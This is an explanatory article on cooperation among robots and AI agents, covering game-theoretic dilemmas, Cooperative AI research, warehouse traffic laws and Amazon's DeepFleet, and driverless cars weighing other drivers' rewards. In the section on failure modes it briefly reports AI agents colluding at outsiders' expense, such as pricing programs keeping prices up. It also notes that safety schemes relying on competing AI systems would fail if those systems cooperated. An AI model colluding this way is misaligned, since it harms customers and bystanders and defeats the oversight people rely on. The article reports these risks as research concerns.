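# Cooperation among robots and AI systems, and whether rules for the common good can be agreed and enforced

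## What cooperation between machines means and why it can fail

Robots and computer programs increasingly choose their own actions, and many do so alongside other robots and programs on roads, in warehouses, in airspace and in online markets. Researchers call such a robot or program an agent, and the person or organisation it acts for its principal. Agents cooperate when they coordinate their actions so that they, or their principals, end up better off than if each had acted independently. Most of the terms for describing when agents will or won't cooperate come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

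### Two robots on a pavement

Suppose two delivery robots from different companies approach each other on a narrow pavement. They can pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If one keeps right and the other left, they block each other. A robot scores 1 if it gets past and 0 if it gets stuck. In the table below and the one after it, the first number in each cell is robot A's score and the second is robot B's.

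| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination problem, in which all the agents gain by matching their choices but may fail to do so. Either side of the pavement would suit both companies, but their robots can still block each other because each has to move before it knows what the other will do.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The pavement example has two obvious equilibria, both robots choosing right and both choosing left. In a third, each robot tosses a coin to choose its side. Neither can do better by abandoning the coin while the other keeps tossing, yet they jam half the time, so an equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome.

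A convention such as "keep right" solves the problem without enforcement, because once each company expects the other's robots to keep right, its own robots do worse if they do anything else. The hard part is agreeing on the convention when two companies have already written their software separately, one for keeping right and one for keeping left, and each would rather the other rewrote its software.

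Now suppose the robots have settled which side each will take, but the gap is tight. Each can give way, by slowing down and pulling in against the wall, or push on at full speed. If both give way, they lose a few seconds and pass, and each scores 3. If one pushes on and the other gives way, the one that pushes on loses no time and scores 5. The other waits for it, and for whatever comes through the gap behind it, and scores 0. If both push on, they meet in the middle and scrape past slowly, and each scores 1.

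| | B gives way | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A pushes on | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by pushing on, whatever B does. If B gives way, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B pushes on, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both push on and get 1, although each could have got 3 if both had given way. Game theorists call this table the prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is the bottom right-hand cell, where both push on. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do so.

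"Always give way" would be a good rule for this pavement, but unlike "keep right" it is not self-enforcing. Each company gains if its robots quietly break the rule, and gains most when the other company's robots keep it. Talking beforehand does not help much in this dilemma, because a robot could announce that it will give way and still score more by pushing on. In the coordination problem, one message ("I am going right") is enough, because the sender has no reason to lie.

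Small changes in the scores can turn one problem into another. If a collision in the middle damaged both robots and scored −1, a robot would do better to pull in when the other pushed ahead. There would then be two equilibria in which the robots make definite choices, each with one robot going through while the other waits. The companies would agree that one robot should give way but disagree about which.

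### What the threat of retaliation can do

Robots that work the same streets meet repeatedly, which changes the payoff calculation. Suppose each robot gives way as long as the other has always given way, but after a single breach pushes on at every later meeting. Game theorists call this plan the grim trigger. The weight of the next meeting relative to this one is δ, a number between 0 and 1. With a δ of 0.9, a point next time is worth nine tenths of a point now. δ can also represent the chance that there will be a next meeting.

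A robot that always gives way to a partner on the same plan collects 3 at every meeting:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A robot that breaks the arrangement today collects 5 once and 1 at every meeting after that:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

The first sum is at least as large as the second when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which comes to

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Cooperation can therefore last if the next round counts at least half as much as this one. With δ at 0.9, keeping the arrangement is worth 30 and breaking it 14. With δ at 0.3, breaking it is worth more, about 5.4 against 4.3. The threshold depends on how much an agent gains by taking advantage of the other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version of the table in which that agent gets 4 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to one third.

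The threat is also believable. Once one robot pushes on every time, the other can do no better than push on too, so it loses nothing by carrying out the punishment.

Conitzer and Oesterheld are cautious about relying on repeated play. Some games, such as nuclear war, have only one round. When a game does repeat, a family of results known as the folk theorem shows that a huge range of outcomes, good and bad, can be equilibria, so the players must still choose which to aim for. Cooperative equilibria can also vanish abruptly. They describe experiments on a model in which players sit in a social network and news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. As the experimenters gradually changed the model's parameters, the set of players who could sustain cooperation went from everybody to nobody.

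To retaliate on the pavement, a robot has to recognise the machine that pushed past it last week, and two robots from large fleets may not meet twice in a year. If robots never forgive a breach, a faulty sensor reading that registers as one ends their cooperation for good. Tit for tat is a gentler strategy that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so a pair can recover once the offender gives way again. It did very well in the computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but a player can sometimes do better by not carrying out the punishment it requires.

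### Two well-meaning agents and a bad equilibrium

Building agents that share our aims, rather than selfish ones, may not be enough to prevent these dilemmas. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a game in which the agents share our aims almost completely and the result is still as bad as it could be.

Two agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality for its own part, a whole number from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the weaker part. People want the service to be as good as possible. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 if its own part is the lower of the two, 2 if the parts are equal, and 0 if its part is the higher. With both at 7, each agent scores 7 + 2 = 9. If A drops to 6, the service falls to 6 but A scores 6 + 4 = 10. B then scores only 6, and its best reply is to drop to 5. The table shows how quality keeps falling as one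 agent at a time switches to its best reply.

| Quality of A's part | Quality of B's part | Quality of the service | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The slide stops when both agents are at quality 0. An agent that raised its quality alone would leave the service at 0 and lose its bonus. No higher pair is stable. If both agents choose the same quality k, each gets k + 2 points, but an agent that goes one step lower gets (k − 1) + 4, which is k + 3. Both choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium of the game, which economists call the Traveler's Dilemma.

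An agent's payoff never differs from the human objective by more than 4, and adding more levels of quality can make the match as close as one likes. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the bonus of 4 is 0.4 per cent of the range, yet the only equilibrium is still 0. This happens because each agent chooses between one level and the next, given what the other is doing, rather than between 1,000 and 0, and at that margin the bonus outweighs the loss. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that optimize only their own agent's payoff to end up at the bad equilibrium too. This is a theoretical prediction about one class of algorithms, and most of their paper is about agents that might do better.

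They also offer a second reading of the game, which is more troubling for machines with different owners. Each agent may be perfectly aligned, but with a different group of people, and the two groups want slightly different things. In the first pavement table, even two robots with exactly the same goal can still block each other. Good intentions in each agent are therefore not enough, because the outcome also depends on what each agent expects the others to do, which its own goals do not determine.

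Real systems have produced cruder versions of this. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a talk on the same work, Conitzer (2023) describes two Amazon booksellers who let programs set the price of a book on fly genetics. One program kept its price at a little over 0.99 times the rival's, the other at about 1.27 times. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about a quarter, which would take a $35 book past $24 million in fewer than sixty rounds. The price did reach about $24 million before somebody stopped it, though little harm was done. The "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-frequency trading programs played a major part, took about 9% off the Dow Jones share index within a very short time.

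### Cooperative AI as a field of research

Researchers have worked on such problems for decades, but the work got a name and a programme in 2020 with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a workshop paper by eight researchers from Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo. In it, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) define cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They expect much of the research on many-agent systems to deal with pure common interest, as in the first pavement table, but hold that researchers will also need to study mixed motives, where problems of trust and deception arise.

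Dafoe and colleagues sort the skills that cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate them with self-driving cars. A car has to understand that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it. It has to communicate, for instance by telling the cars behind it in a narrow car park that it is waiting for another driver to pull out. Commitment, a promise that an agent cannot later break or cannot break without a loss, matters when a car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second car may let it in, but only if the first will keep moving across and not stay in front of it. Institutions are arrangements for whole populations of drivers, such as a congestion charge. In the prisoner's dilemma, understanding and communication alone do not remove the temptation to defect, but commitments and institutions can change the payoffs.

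Machines, unlike people, can meet copies of themselves. Suppose two robots running the same software face the choice in the second pavement table. By one line of reasoning, each should give way, because its copy will very probably make the same choice, and both do better if they give way than if they push on. On the usual analysis, each robot still does better by pushing on, whatever its copy does, because one robot's choice does not cause the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the disagreement to two rival theories of rational decision, evidential and causal, which philosophers have debated since 1969. They add that this literature gives engineers little guidance on how to build an agent that would cooperate with its copy.

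When agents of different owners do fail one another, or fail the rest of us, the failure takes one of three forms, depending on what the agents stand to gain:

- Miscoordination: the agents want the same outcome and miss it, like the robots that step to the same side.
- Conflict: the agents want different outcomes and throw away gains that both could have had. Both pavement robots push on, or neither will be the one to wait.
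- Collusion: the agents cooperate, and people outside the group pay for it, as customers do when pricing programs keep prices up together.

Cooperation between machines does not always serve the common good, because machines can collude at other people's expense. Two delivery companies could teach their robots to pass each other smoothly by taking the whole width of the pavement, leaving a woman with a pushchair to step into the road. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of their own field. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some schemes for keeping AI safe depend on AI systems competing with one another, so those schemes would fail if the systems cooperated.

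### Daniela Rus on machines, people and laws

Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has built robots for about thirty years, including robots that work in groups. Her best-known remarks on collaboration, however, are about people and machines, and they respond to worries about jobs. In *Rise of the robots* (*Financial Times* magazine), Rus (2018) wrote that technology and people "do not have to be in competition", because machines are better at crunching numbers and lifting heavy objects, and people are better at creativity and abstract thought. The call to collaborate rather than compete with artificial intelligence appears in the magazine's summary above the article. Rus had used similar words at a conference in 2017, where she wanted people and machines to be collaborators and not competitors, according to MIT Technology Review's *More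 evidence that humans and machines are better when they team up*.

Daniela Rus writes about cooperation among machines as something engineers work on. In *Robots are coming*, her 2015 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, she says that current research aims to improve the way robots "cooperate with one another and with humans", and she imagines driverless cars that coordinate to cut traffic and waiting times. *The Machines from Our Future* (Rus, 2022) counts engaging with people and other machines among the main tasks of robotics. Her group also helped build a fleet of small boats that assemble themselves into bridges and platforms. *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize* (Gordon and Shipps, 2026) reports that the selection committee for the July 2026 award cited her self-organising robot collectives. She does not argue in any of these sources that machines with different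 owners ought to cooperate. The question does not arise for a fleet of boats from one laboratory, since they all have the same principal.

In a 2026 interview, NOVA's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, Rus distinguishes problems that have technical solutions from problems that need social compacts and laws. Her examples are of misuse, such as an attacker taking over a car's controls through Wi-Fi or sending hundreds of phishing messages. She is not discussing rival robots, but the distinction applies to them too. Two companies can solve the first pavement problem by adding a line of code to each robot. The second requires a law or agreement that binds them both, because each has a reason to remove the code.

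Even a rule written into a robot's code works only if the machines and people around the robot follow the rule too. Rus said in Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026) that Boston's drivers cause difficulties for a robot car designed on the assumption that people follow the rules.

### Four questions for any shared rule

The same four questions apply to any rule meant to make machines cooperate, whether in a warehouse or a market: who wrote it, who accepted it, what enforces it, and whom it leaves out.

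One of the two companies, an industry standards body, or the city might write the rule for the pavement, and each would probably write a different one. A company that owns most of the robots in town can choose the side of the pavement its robots already use and wait for the others to follow. Whoever writes the rule, a robot that obeys it has not agreed to it. The robot's principal may have agreed, or may simply have bought a machine with the rule built in.

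The rule "keep right" enforces itself, but "always give way" needs the prospect that the agents will meet again, a sanction (a penalty for breaking the rule), or a commitment that the companies cannot secretly undo. Designers can also change a car's aims so that it gives some weight to the other driver's reward, but the quality game shows the risk of relying on that alone.

The last question is the easiest to forget because the people a rule leaves out are seldom present when somebody writes it. In her 2024 book *The Heart and the Chip*, Rus remarks that what counts as a good or bad use of a robot depends on your perspective. Calling a rule good for the group requires a welfare measure, a formula that combines the outcomes for everyone affected into a single ranking, and somebody has to decide who counts as affected. Each cell in both pavement tables has a number for each of the two robots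 but none for the woman with the pushchair.

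## Warehouse robots under one owner

Cooperation should be easiest in a warehouse where one company owns all the robots. The company has a single goal, to move goods quickly and cheaply, and the robots follow their software. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes two kinds of warehouse floor. On storage floors, robots dock under shelving pods, lift them and carry them to workstations. On sortation floors, each robot takes one package at a time to a drop-off point. Hundreds of robots can share a floor, and they still block one another even though they have the same owner.

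The owner can prevent jams by central planning, in which one computer assigns a path to every robot. The owner can also set traffic rules in advance, called a social law, and let each robot plan its own path within them.

### Two robots and a one-way system

In this example, a tiny warehouse has two aisles, each five cells long, with a block of shelves between them. Short cross-aisles join the two aisles at both ends. A cell holds one robot, and at each time step a robot moves one cell or waits. Robot R starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right. Robot S must make the opposite trip. The arrows show a one-way rule that the owner might impose.

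| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → (R starts) | → | → | → | ↓ (S starts) |
| ↑ | shelf | shelf | shelf | ↓ |
| ↑ | ← | ← | ← | ← |

Without the rule, each robot takes the shortest path, which is 4 steps along the top aisle. After one step, R is in column 2, S is in column 4, and both want column 3. Suppose R gets it. The robots now block each other, and if each waits for the other to move, they will wait forever. S could instead back out and take the bottom aisle, but it has already lost 3 time steps and needs another 8.

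| | Time steps for R | Time steps for S |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, each robot alone on the floor | 4 | 4 |
| No rule, both on the floor, neither backs out | never arrives | never arrives |
| No rule, both on the floor, S backs out | 4 | 11 |
| One-way rule | 4 | 8 |

The one-way rule adds 4 steps to every trip S makes, even when the top aisle is empty. Suppose S meets R in this way on a share p of its trips and backs out each time. Without the rule, its average trip takes 4(1 − p) + 11p = 4 + 7p steps, which is more than the 8 steps it takes with the rule only if p is above 4/7. If the robots can't back out, one meeting blocks the aisle permanently, so the rule is worth having even if such meetings are rare.

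A central planner could do better than the rule. It would send S round by the bottom when R is coming and straight along the top when the aisle is free. To do that, it needs information about both trips and has to plan them together.

The one-way rule prevents only head-on deadlock. Robots would still be stuck if they filled all 12 cells of the loop and each waited for the cell ahead to empty.

### Why planning every path together is hard

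Planning trips together is easy for two robots but gets much harder as more are added. On an open grid, each robot can move to one of up to four neighbouring cells or stay put, so it has up to five choices at every step. Ten robots therefore have up to about 9.8 million possible joint moves per step, and twenty have up to about 95 trillion, while a planner has to look many steps ahead.

Programmers avoid searching all these combinations. In prioritised planning, the computer plans one robot's path, then treats that robot as a moving obstacle when it plans the next. Conflict-based search starts with a separate path for every robot, looks for a collision, and replans with one or the other robot barred from that cell at that moment. According to the survey in *DeepFleet*, such methods often work very well with simplified robots but are hard to scale once the model includes how real robots accelerate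 and turn. According to MIT IDSS, the university's institute for data and systems research, even the best path-finding algorithms have difficulty keeping up with 800 robots in a warehouse. Researchers at the institute trained a model to predict which areas of the floor to decongest first.

Amazon has also avoided planning all its robots' paths together. Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes a planner that worked out each robot's path separately, ignoring the other robots, because optimising all the paths at once would be "prohibitively time consuming". The company's researchers added a model that forecasts delays at each point on the floor over the next 60 seconds, so that the planner could route each robot around them. In simulations based on real robot trajectories, Amazon's researchers report 4.4% more throughput in sortation centres.

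### What makes a social law useful

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for an approach between planning everything centrally and leaving robots to resolve conflicts as they arise. One of their examples was a project to put 100 or so mobile robots in a Stanford building, with members of the department each programming their own. Nobody would want to reprogram all the robots whenever one joined or left. Without common rules, though, the robots might have to negotiate at every step or overload a central arbiter with requests. A convention such as "keep to the right of the path" would remove all head-on collisions without negotiation or a central arbiter.

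In their model, a social law is a list of prohibitions. Each names an action and the conditions under which an agent may not take it, such as "do not move left in the top aisle". The designer also chooses a set of focal states, which are situations that agents may need to start from or reach, such as standing at a particular shelf. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to bring it to any other focal state. The plan must work whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey the law too.

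The small warehouse shows how demanding this is. If every cell is a focal state, and robots must keep moving as well as follow the one-way rule, they all circulate in step. None can block another, and each can reach any cell within 11 steps, so the law is useful. If the owner made the bottom aisle run from left to right as well, robots would still never meet head-on in an aisle, but one that had crossed to the right-hand side could never get back. That law would be useless, and so would a ban on all movement, though the ban would prevent every collision. With no law at all, another robot could park on the cell that R needs.

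Each prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but removes options an agent might have needed. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) later proposed choosing a useful law with as few constraints as possible, to leave each agent the most room to adapt when its abilities or goals change.

### Traffic laws with guarantees

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote several traffic laws for a square grid with n cells on each side and fewer than n robots, all moving in step. The simplest sends every robot along one winding loop that passes through every cell. Robots that cannot sense anything can follow it without colliding, but the trips are long. On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot must travel 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

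Their main law assumes that a robot can detect others one cell away. The law lays a coarse network of one-way roads over the grid. Neighbouring rows run in opposite directions, and so do neighbouring columns. The first robot to arrive at a junction goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the column goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the roads for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block it follows an entry lane, waits for a long, prescribed time, and then passes through its destination on the way to a common exit point.

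Robots cannot collide inside the block because no two are ever the same distance from the exit point. Once under way, each robot moves one cell closer to that point at every step, so a robot that entered earlier is always nearer to it than one that entered later.

Let t be the number of steps a robot would need if it were alone on the grid. A robot starting from rest needs c steps' worth of time and energy for its first move, where c is more than 1.

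| Law | What robots must sense | Number of robots | Guaranteed time to reach a destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop through every cell | nothing | fewer than n | in proportion to n² |
| One-way roads, with a long wait in the block | robots one cell away | in proportion to √n at most | t + 2n, plus smaller terms |
| One-way roads, without the long wait | robots one cell away | in proportion to √n at most | about c × t |
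| Repeated laps, with free choice among shortest paths on one leg | nothing | fewer than n | 4n |

The law with the long wait makes a trip take about three times as long as on an empty grid. It uses almost no extra energy on long trips, because a robot can switch off its engine while it waits. If robots start quickly (c = 1.5), dropping the wait cuts the trip to about one and a half times the empty-grid time.

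The guarantees for the one-way roads hold only when the floor is nearly empty. A limit of √n means around ten robots on a 100-by-100 grid. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a fleet of 2,000 would need a grid 4 million cells wide. The lap rule allows far more robots but gives them less choice, and a robot with several errands may need several laps. Shoham and Tennenholtz call their grid idealised and offer it mainly as a demonstration. Their demonstration proves that robots can plan without a central controller or negotiation and still be certain of arriving.

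### How hard it is to find a law

Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote these traffic laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could find a useful law for any set of agents, given the agents' states, actions and candidate laws. They proved this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists doubt such a method exists.

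The proof turns a puzzle called 3-SAT into a problem of law design. The puzzle is to set yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a long list holds, and each condition can be satisfied in three ways. In the proof, each condition becomes a stage that an agent has to get through. The agent has three actions that might take it to the next stage, but each works only if the law forbids the opposite action. Any law that lets the agent reach the last stage therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, so a fast way to find useful laws would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

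Trying every law becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. If a law can forbid or permit each of 20 actions, there are about a million laws to try. With 60 actions there are more than a billion billion, and a computer that checked a million a second would need over 36,000 years.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and an engineer can often see, without running a search, that a one-way system works. Planning a path under an existing law is a separate problem, so the result doesn't make the robots' daily work hard. A designer can also spend weeks finding the law, because it has to be found only once as long as the robots and the floor stay the same, whereas central planning has to produce new paths all day.

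Finding a useful law is also easier in some kinds of system. An agent's state may split into parts, such as a robot's location, its orientation and the position of its arm. If only a few laws affect how each part changes, the time needed to find a useful law grows only as a power of the number of states. For systems that instead limit the number of moves available in each state, Shoham and Tennenholtz had to add three more conditions: few focal states, plans whose course is fully predictable, and short plans. If any one of these is dropped, the problem becomes NP-complete again.

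If NP-complete problems can't be solved quickly, as mathematicians believe, the result means that no program can quickly find a useful law, or report that none exists, for every set of robots and every floor layout. An owner who keeps changing the layout or buying new kinds of robot may have to repeat the search each time.

### A chair assembled with a few drops

Robots that build something together need more than traffic rules, because they have to handle the same object. Daniela Rus's group at MIT worked on this problem with three robots that assembled a chair. Hardesty explains in *How to help robots work together* that the hardest planning problem is deciding how each robot should grip each part. A grip that suits one step may leave no room for the robot that joins in at the next.

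The group's algorithm puts off the hard decisions:

1. It first makes a plan that ignores the problem of grips. The robots put everything down after each step and start the next one afresh.
2. It then looks at one robot and one part at a time. If a single grip will do for two consecutive steps without affecting any other robot, the algorithm adds that grip to the plan.
3. It returns to the cases it postponed, and now allows itself to change what one or two other robots do.
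4. If that fails, it postpones the decision again and later considers wider changes.

The algorithm has a workable plan from the start, so the user can stop it at any time. The drawback is that the robots may have to deliberately release a part and grasp it again. In some simulations, the algorithm took minutes to find a plan with just a few of these releases, while the best plan took hours to compute. In others, the best plan would have taken millennia to compute, but the algorithm still found a workable one.

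Whether a quick plan is better depends on how often the robots will use it. Suppose three drops add a minute to each chair, and the perfect plan takes two hours longer to compute. The quick plan is faster for a single chair, but after 120 chairs the perfect plan has saved as much time as it took to compute. If the perfect plan would take millennia to compute, the quick plan is better for any realistic number of chairs.

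### Amazon's million robots and DeepFleet

Amazon entered warehouse robotics in 2012, when it bought the Massachusetts company Kiva Systems. By mid-2025 it had deployed its millionth robot, and its fleet worked in more than 300 facilities, according to *Amazon’s Robot Fleet Hits 1-Million Milestone, Boosts Efficiency by 10%* (Ticong, 2025). At the same time, the company announced DeepFleet, a set of models trained on records of its robots' movements.

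DeepFleet is a trained model that predicts traffic among Amazon's warehouse robots. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains why Amazon uses a model for this rather than a simulation, even though it knows exactly what software its robots run. Simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans. A trained model can estimate much faster where congestion will form.

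Amazon announced in June 2025 that its DeepFleet model "will improve" the travel efficiency of its robot fleet by 10% (*Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet*, reprinted by Field Technologies Online, 2025). Amazon Science later presented the 10% as a gain already made, through better assignment of tasks and routes around congestion. It gives no baseline. Readers can't tell whether Amazon compared the same floors before and after, or whether the 10% refers to distance, time or packages delivered.

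The technical paper, *DeepFleet*, tests how well four models predict robot movements and does not include the 10% figure. The researchers held back seven days of data from seven warehouse floors, had each model forecast 60 seconds ahead, and compared the forecasts with what the robots had done. One measure was the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. The best model's error on this share was 3.4%, so if robots really lost 20% of their time, the forecast would be about 19.3% or 20.7%. The worst model, which treated the floor as an image, had an error of 187%.

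The best model's input covers only one robot, its 30 nearest neighbours, and the closest cells and objects. It was more accurate on most measures than a model nearly nine times its size that covered the whole floor. This suggests that much of the traffic depends on local encounters, which is encouraging for anyone who wants robots to plan for themselves under simple rules. The comparison is rough, though, because the models also differed in design and amount of training data.

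Amazon's warehouse floors combine central control with something close to social laws. A coordinator assigns the tasks. The researchers represent the floor as a map of permitted moves, on which an aisle can be one-way. In their simulations, a robot reserves the cells it is about to cross and waits if another robot has already reserved one. Shoham and Tennenholtz's junctions are also first come, first served.

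In October 2025 Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, but by February 2026 the company no longer used it in operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). In June 2026 Amazon announced a new version of Proteus, a robot that moves heavy carts, as part of a €10 billion investment in its European network (BNN Bloomberg, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026). Workers will be able to give it a task in ordinary language, and it will work out the priority, route and timing. *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* (FreightWaves) reports that Amazon has just over a million robots in total and that the new Proteus is still in the laboratory, with deployment in Europe due in the first half of 2027.

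### What a single owner removes

Having a single owner removes most of the obstacles to cooperation, though the computing is still hard. The first is disagreement over the goal. In the second pavement game, where each robot could give way or push on, a company that owned both robots would add up their scores. The total is 6 if both give way, 5 if one pushes on, and 2 if both push on, so the owner would have both give way, and there would be no dilemma. In the small warehouse, the one-way rule makes S travel twice as far as R, which matters to the owner only as part of the total. If S belonged to another company, that company would want the arrows reversed.

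Single ownership also removes the problem of private information. Amazon's models receive each robot's position, heading, destination and load, and Amazon would gain nothing if a robot misreported them. Rival operators might prefer to hide where their machines are going, or claim that every delivery is urgent.

The motive to cheat disappears for the same reason. S would save 4 steps by going the wrong way along the top aisle when nothing was coming, but a robot in a company's fleet doesn't itself benefit from the saving. A faulty robot can still break a rule. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that all agents obey, and listed what happens when some don't as an open question. Tennenholtz (1998) conceded that if each agent has a different designer, following some laws may be irrational.

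The owner can therefore rely on regimentation, which means hard constraints on what an agent can do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from enforcement by monitoring and sanctions. To stop robots going the wrong way down an aisle, for example, the owner deletes that move from the map.

Amazon writes the rules for its robots, and no other robot owner has to accept them. The rules also affect the people who work alongside the robots, which a measure of how efficiently robots travel does not capture. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* cites the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of trade unions, which found that Amazon employed 39% of US warehouse workers in 2024 but accounted for 56% of serious injuries. Those figures do not show how many of the injuries involved robots. Amazon says its robots make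 the work safer.

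## Driverless cars that give weight to other drivers

The cars on a public road belong to many different people and companies, so no single owner can add up everyone's delays and tell each car what to do. Traffic law settles who has priority, but much of what keeps traffic moving is voluntary. Many drivers with priority slow down to let an oncoming car turn across the road, or drop back to let another car join a busy highway, though they usually don't have to. In 2019 Daniela Rus and her colleagues published a way to express this consideration as a number that a driverless car could use.

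*Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) responds to the problem of driverless cars that drove too cautiously. It takes the example of a left turn in the United States, where the turning car has to cross oncoming traffic. On a busy road a gap may never come, and human drivers get across because somebody slows down for them. A driverless car that can't tell who is about to slow down has to keep waiting. Caution can also be dangerous. In an analysis of Californian crashes cited in the paper, human drivers had run into the back of the driverless car 57% of the time, often because it did something they had not expected.

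### An angle for how much another driver counts

Psychologists use a measure called social value orientation to describe how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's. It takes the form of an angle, φ. If r1 is a driver's own reward and r2 is the other driver's, the first driver's overall score is

g1 = cos(φ) · r1 + sin(φ) · r2

The rewards can include delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars. For simplicity, suppose only time matters. An oncoming car could yield to a car waiting to turn left, delaying the oncoming driver by 2 seconds and saving the turning driver 6. The last column of the table shows how yielding changes the oncoming driver's score.

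| Type of driver | Angle φ | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward | Change in score from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −5.7 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | +2.8 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 | +6 |

The oncoming driver yields if the change is positive:

−2 · cos(φ) + 6 · sin(φ) > 0, which means tan(φ) > 2/6 = 1/3

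That is an angle above about 18°. A driver at 18° values another person's time only a third as much as their own, so even fairly selfish drivers will yield when it delays them little and helps the other person a lot. If yielding delayed the driver by 5 seconds and still saved the other person 6, the driver would need an angle of about 40° to yield.

At 45° a driver maximises the sum of the two rewards, which is only one way to judge what is good for a group. Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which about half of people were prosocial and about 40% were individualistic, or egoistic. A car that assumed everybody was selfish would therefore often be wrong.

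Weights like these can also remove the dilemma from the second pavement game, in which two robots each choose whether to give way or push on. Suppose both robots have the same angle. If the other robot gives way, giving way scores 3cos(φ) + 3sin(φ) and pushing on scores 5cos(φ), so giving way is better when tan(φ) is above 2/3, or about 34°. If the other robot pushes on, giving way is better at any angle above 14°. Two robots at 45° would therefore both give way without a penalty or a threat.

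### How the car estimates another driver's angle

A driverless car can't ask the people around it how considerate they are, so it has to work this out from how they drive. The procedure repeats as the traffic moves:

1. The car records the position and movement of every nearby vehicle.
2. It updates its estimate of each driver's angle.
3. It sets its own angle. The user can choose this, or it can depend on the situation, with a more competitive setting for merging, for example.
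4. It plans its own path and predicts everyone else's in a single calculation.
5. It carries out its part of the plan.

In the second step, the car considers a range of possible angles for the other driver and calculates the path that each would produce. An egoistic oncoming driver, for example, would keep going, and a prosocial one would start to brake. The car then compares each path with what the driver actually does, and rates an angle as more likely the more closely its path matches.

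These calculations also require the rewards, which the researchers estimated from recordings of human drivers on a US highway. They inferred what rewards would explain the way people drove.

The fourth step is circular, because the best path for each car depends on what the others do. A computer could work out each car's best reply in turn until none of them changed, but that might take too long in moving traffic. Schwarting and colleagues combine all the drivers' problems into one, which standard software can solve to find a Nash equilibrium that keeps to the safety constraints.

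In a simulated left turn, the driverless car waited for two egoistic cars to pass, then turned in front of an altruistic third car that slowed down. In a simulated merge, the researchers gave the other driver an angle of 80°. The car's estimate of that angle was poor at first, became accurate once the two vehicles had to interact, and became less accurate again afterwards. A car therefore can't estimate another driver's angle well until that driver has to make a choice that affects the car.

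### What the highway test measured

The researchers tested their predictions on 92 merges in recordings of congested traffic on US Highway 101. They compared the paths the cars took with the paths each method predicted. The baseline method treated the other cars as moving obstacles that stayed in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Squared error in position, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 |
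| Game in which every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle estimated throughout | 0.753 |

Treating driving as a game between selfish people removes only about 5% of the error, and most of the improvement comes from the angle. The headline figure of 25% is the reduction in squared error, which falls to 0.753 of its baseline. The square root of 0.753 is about 0.87, so the typical error in distance falls by about 13%.

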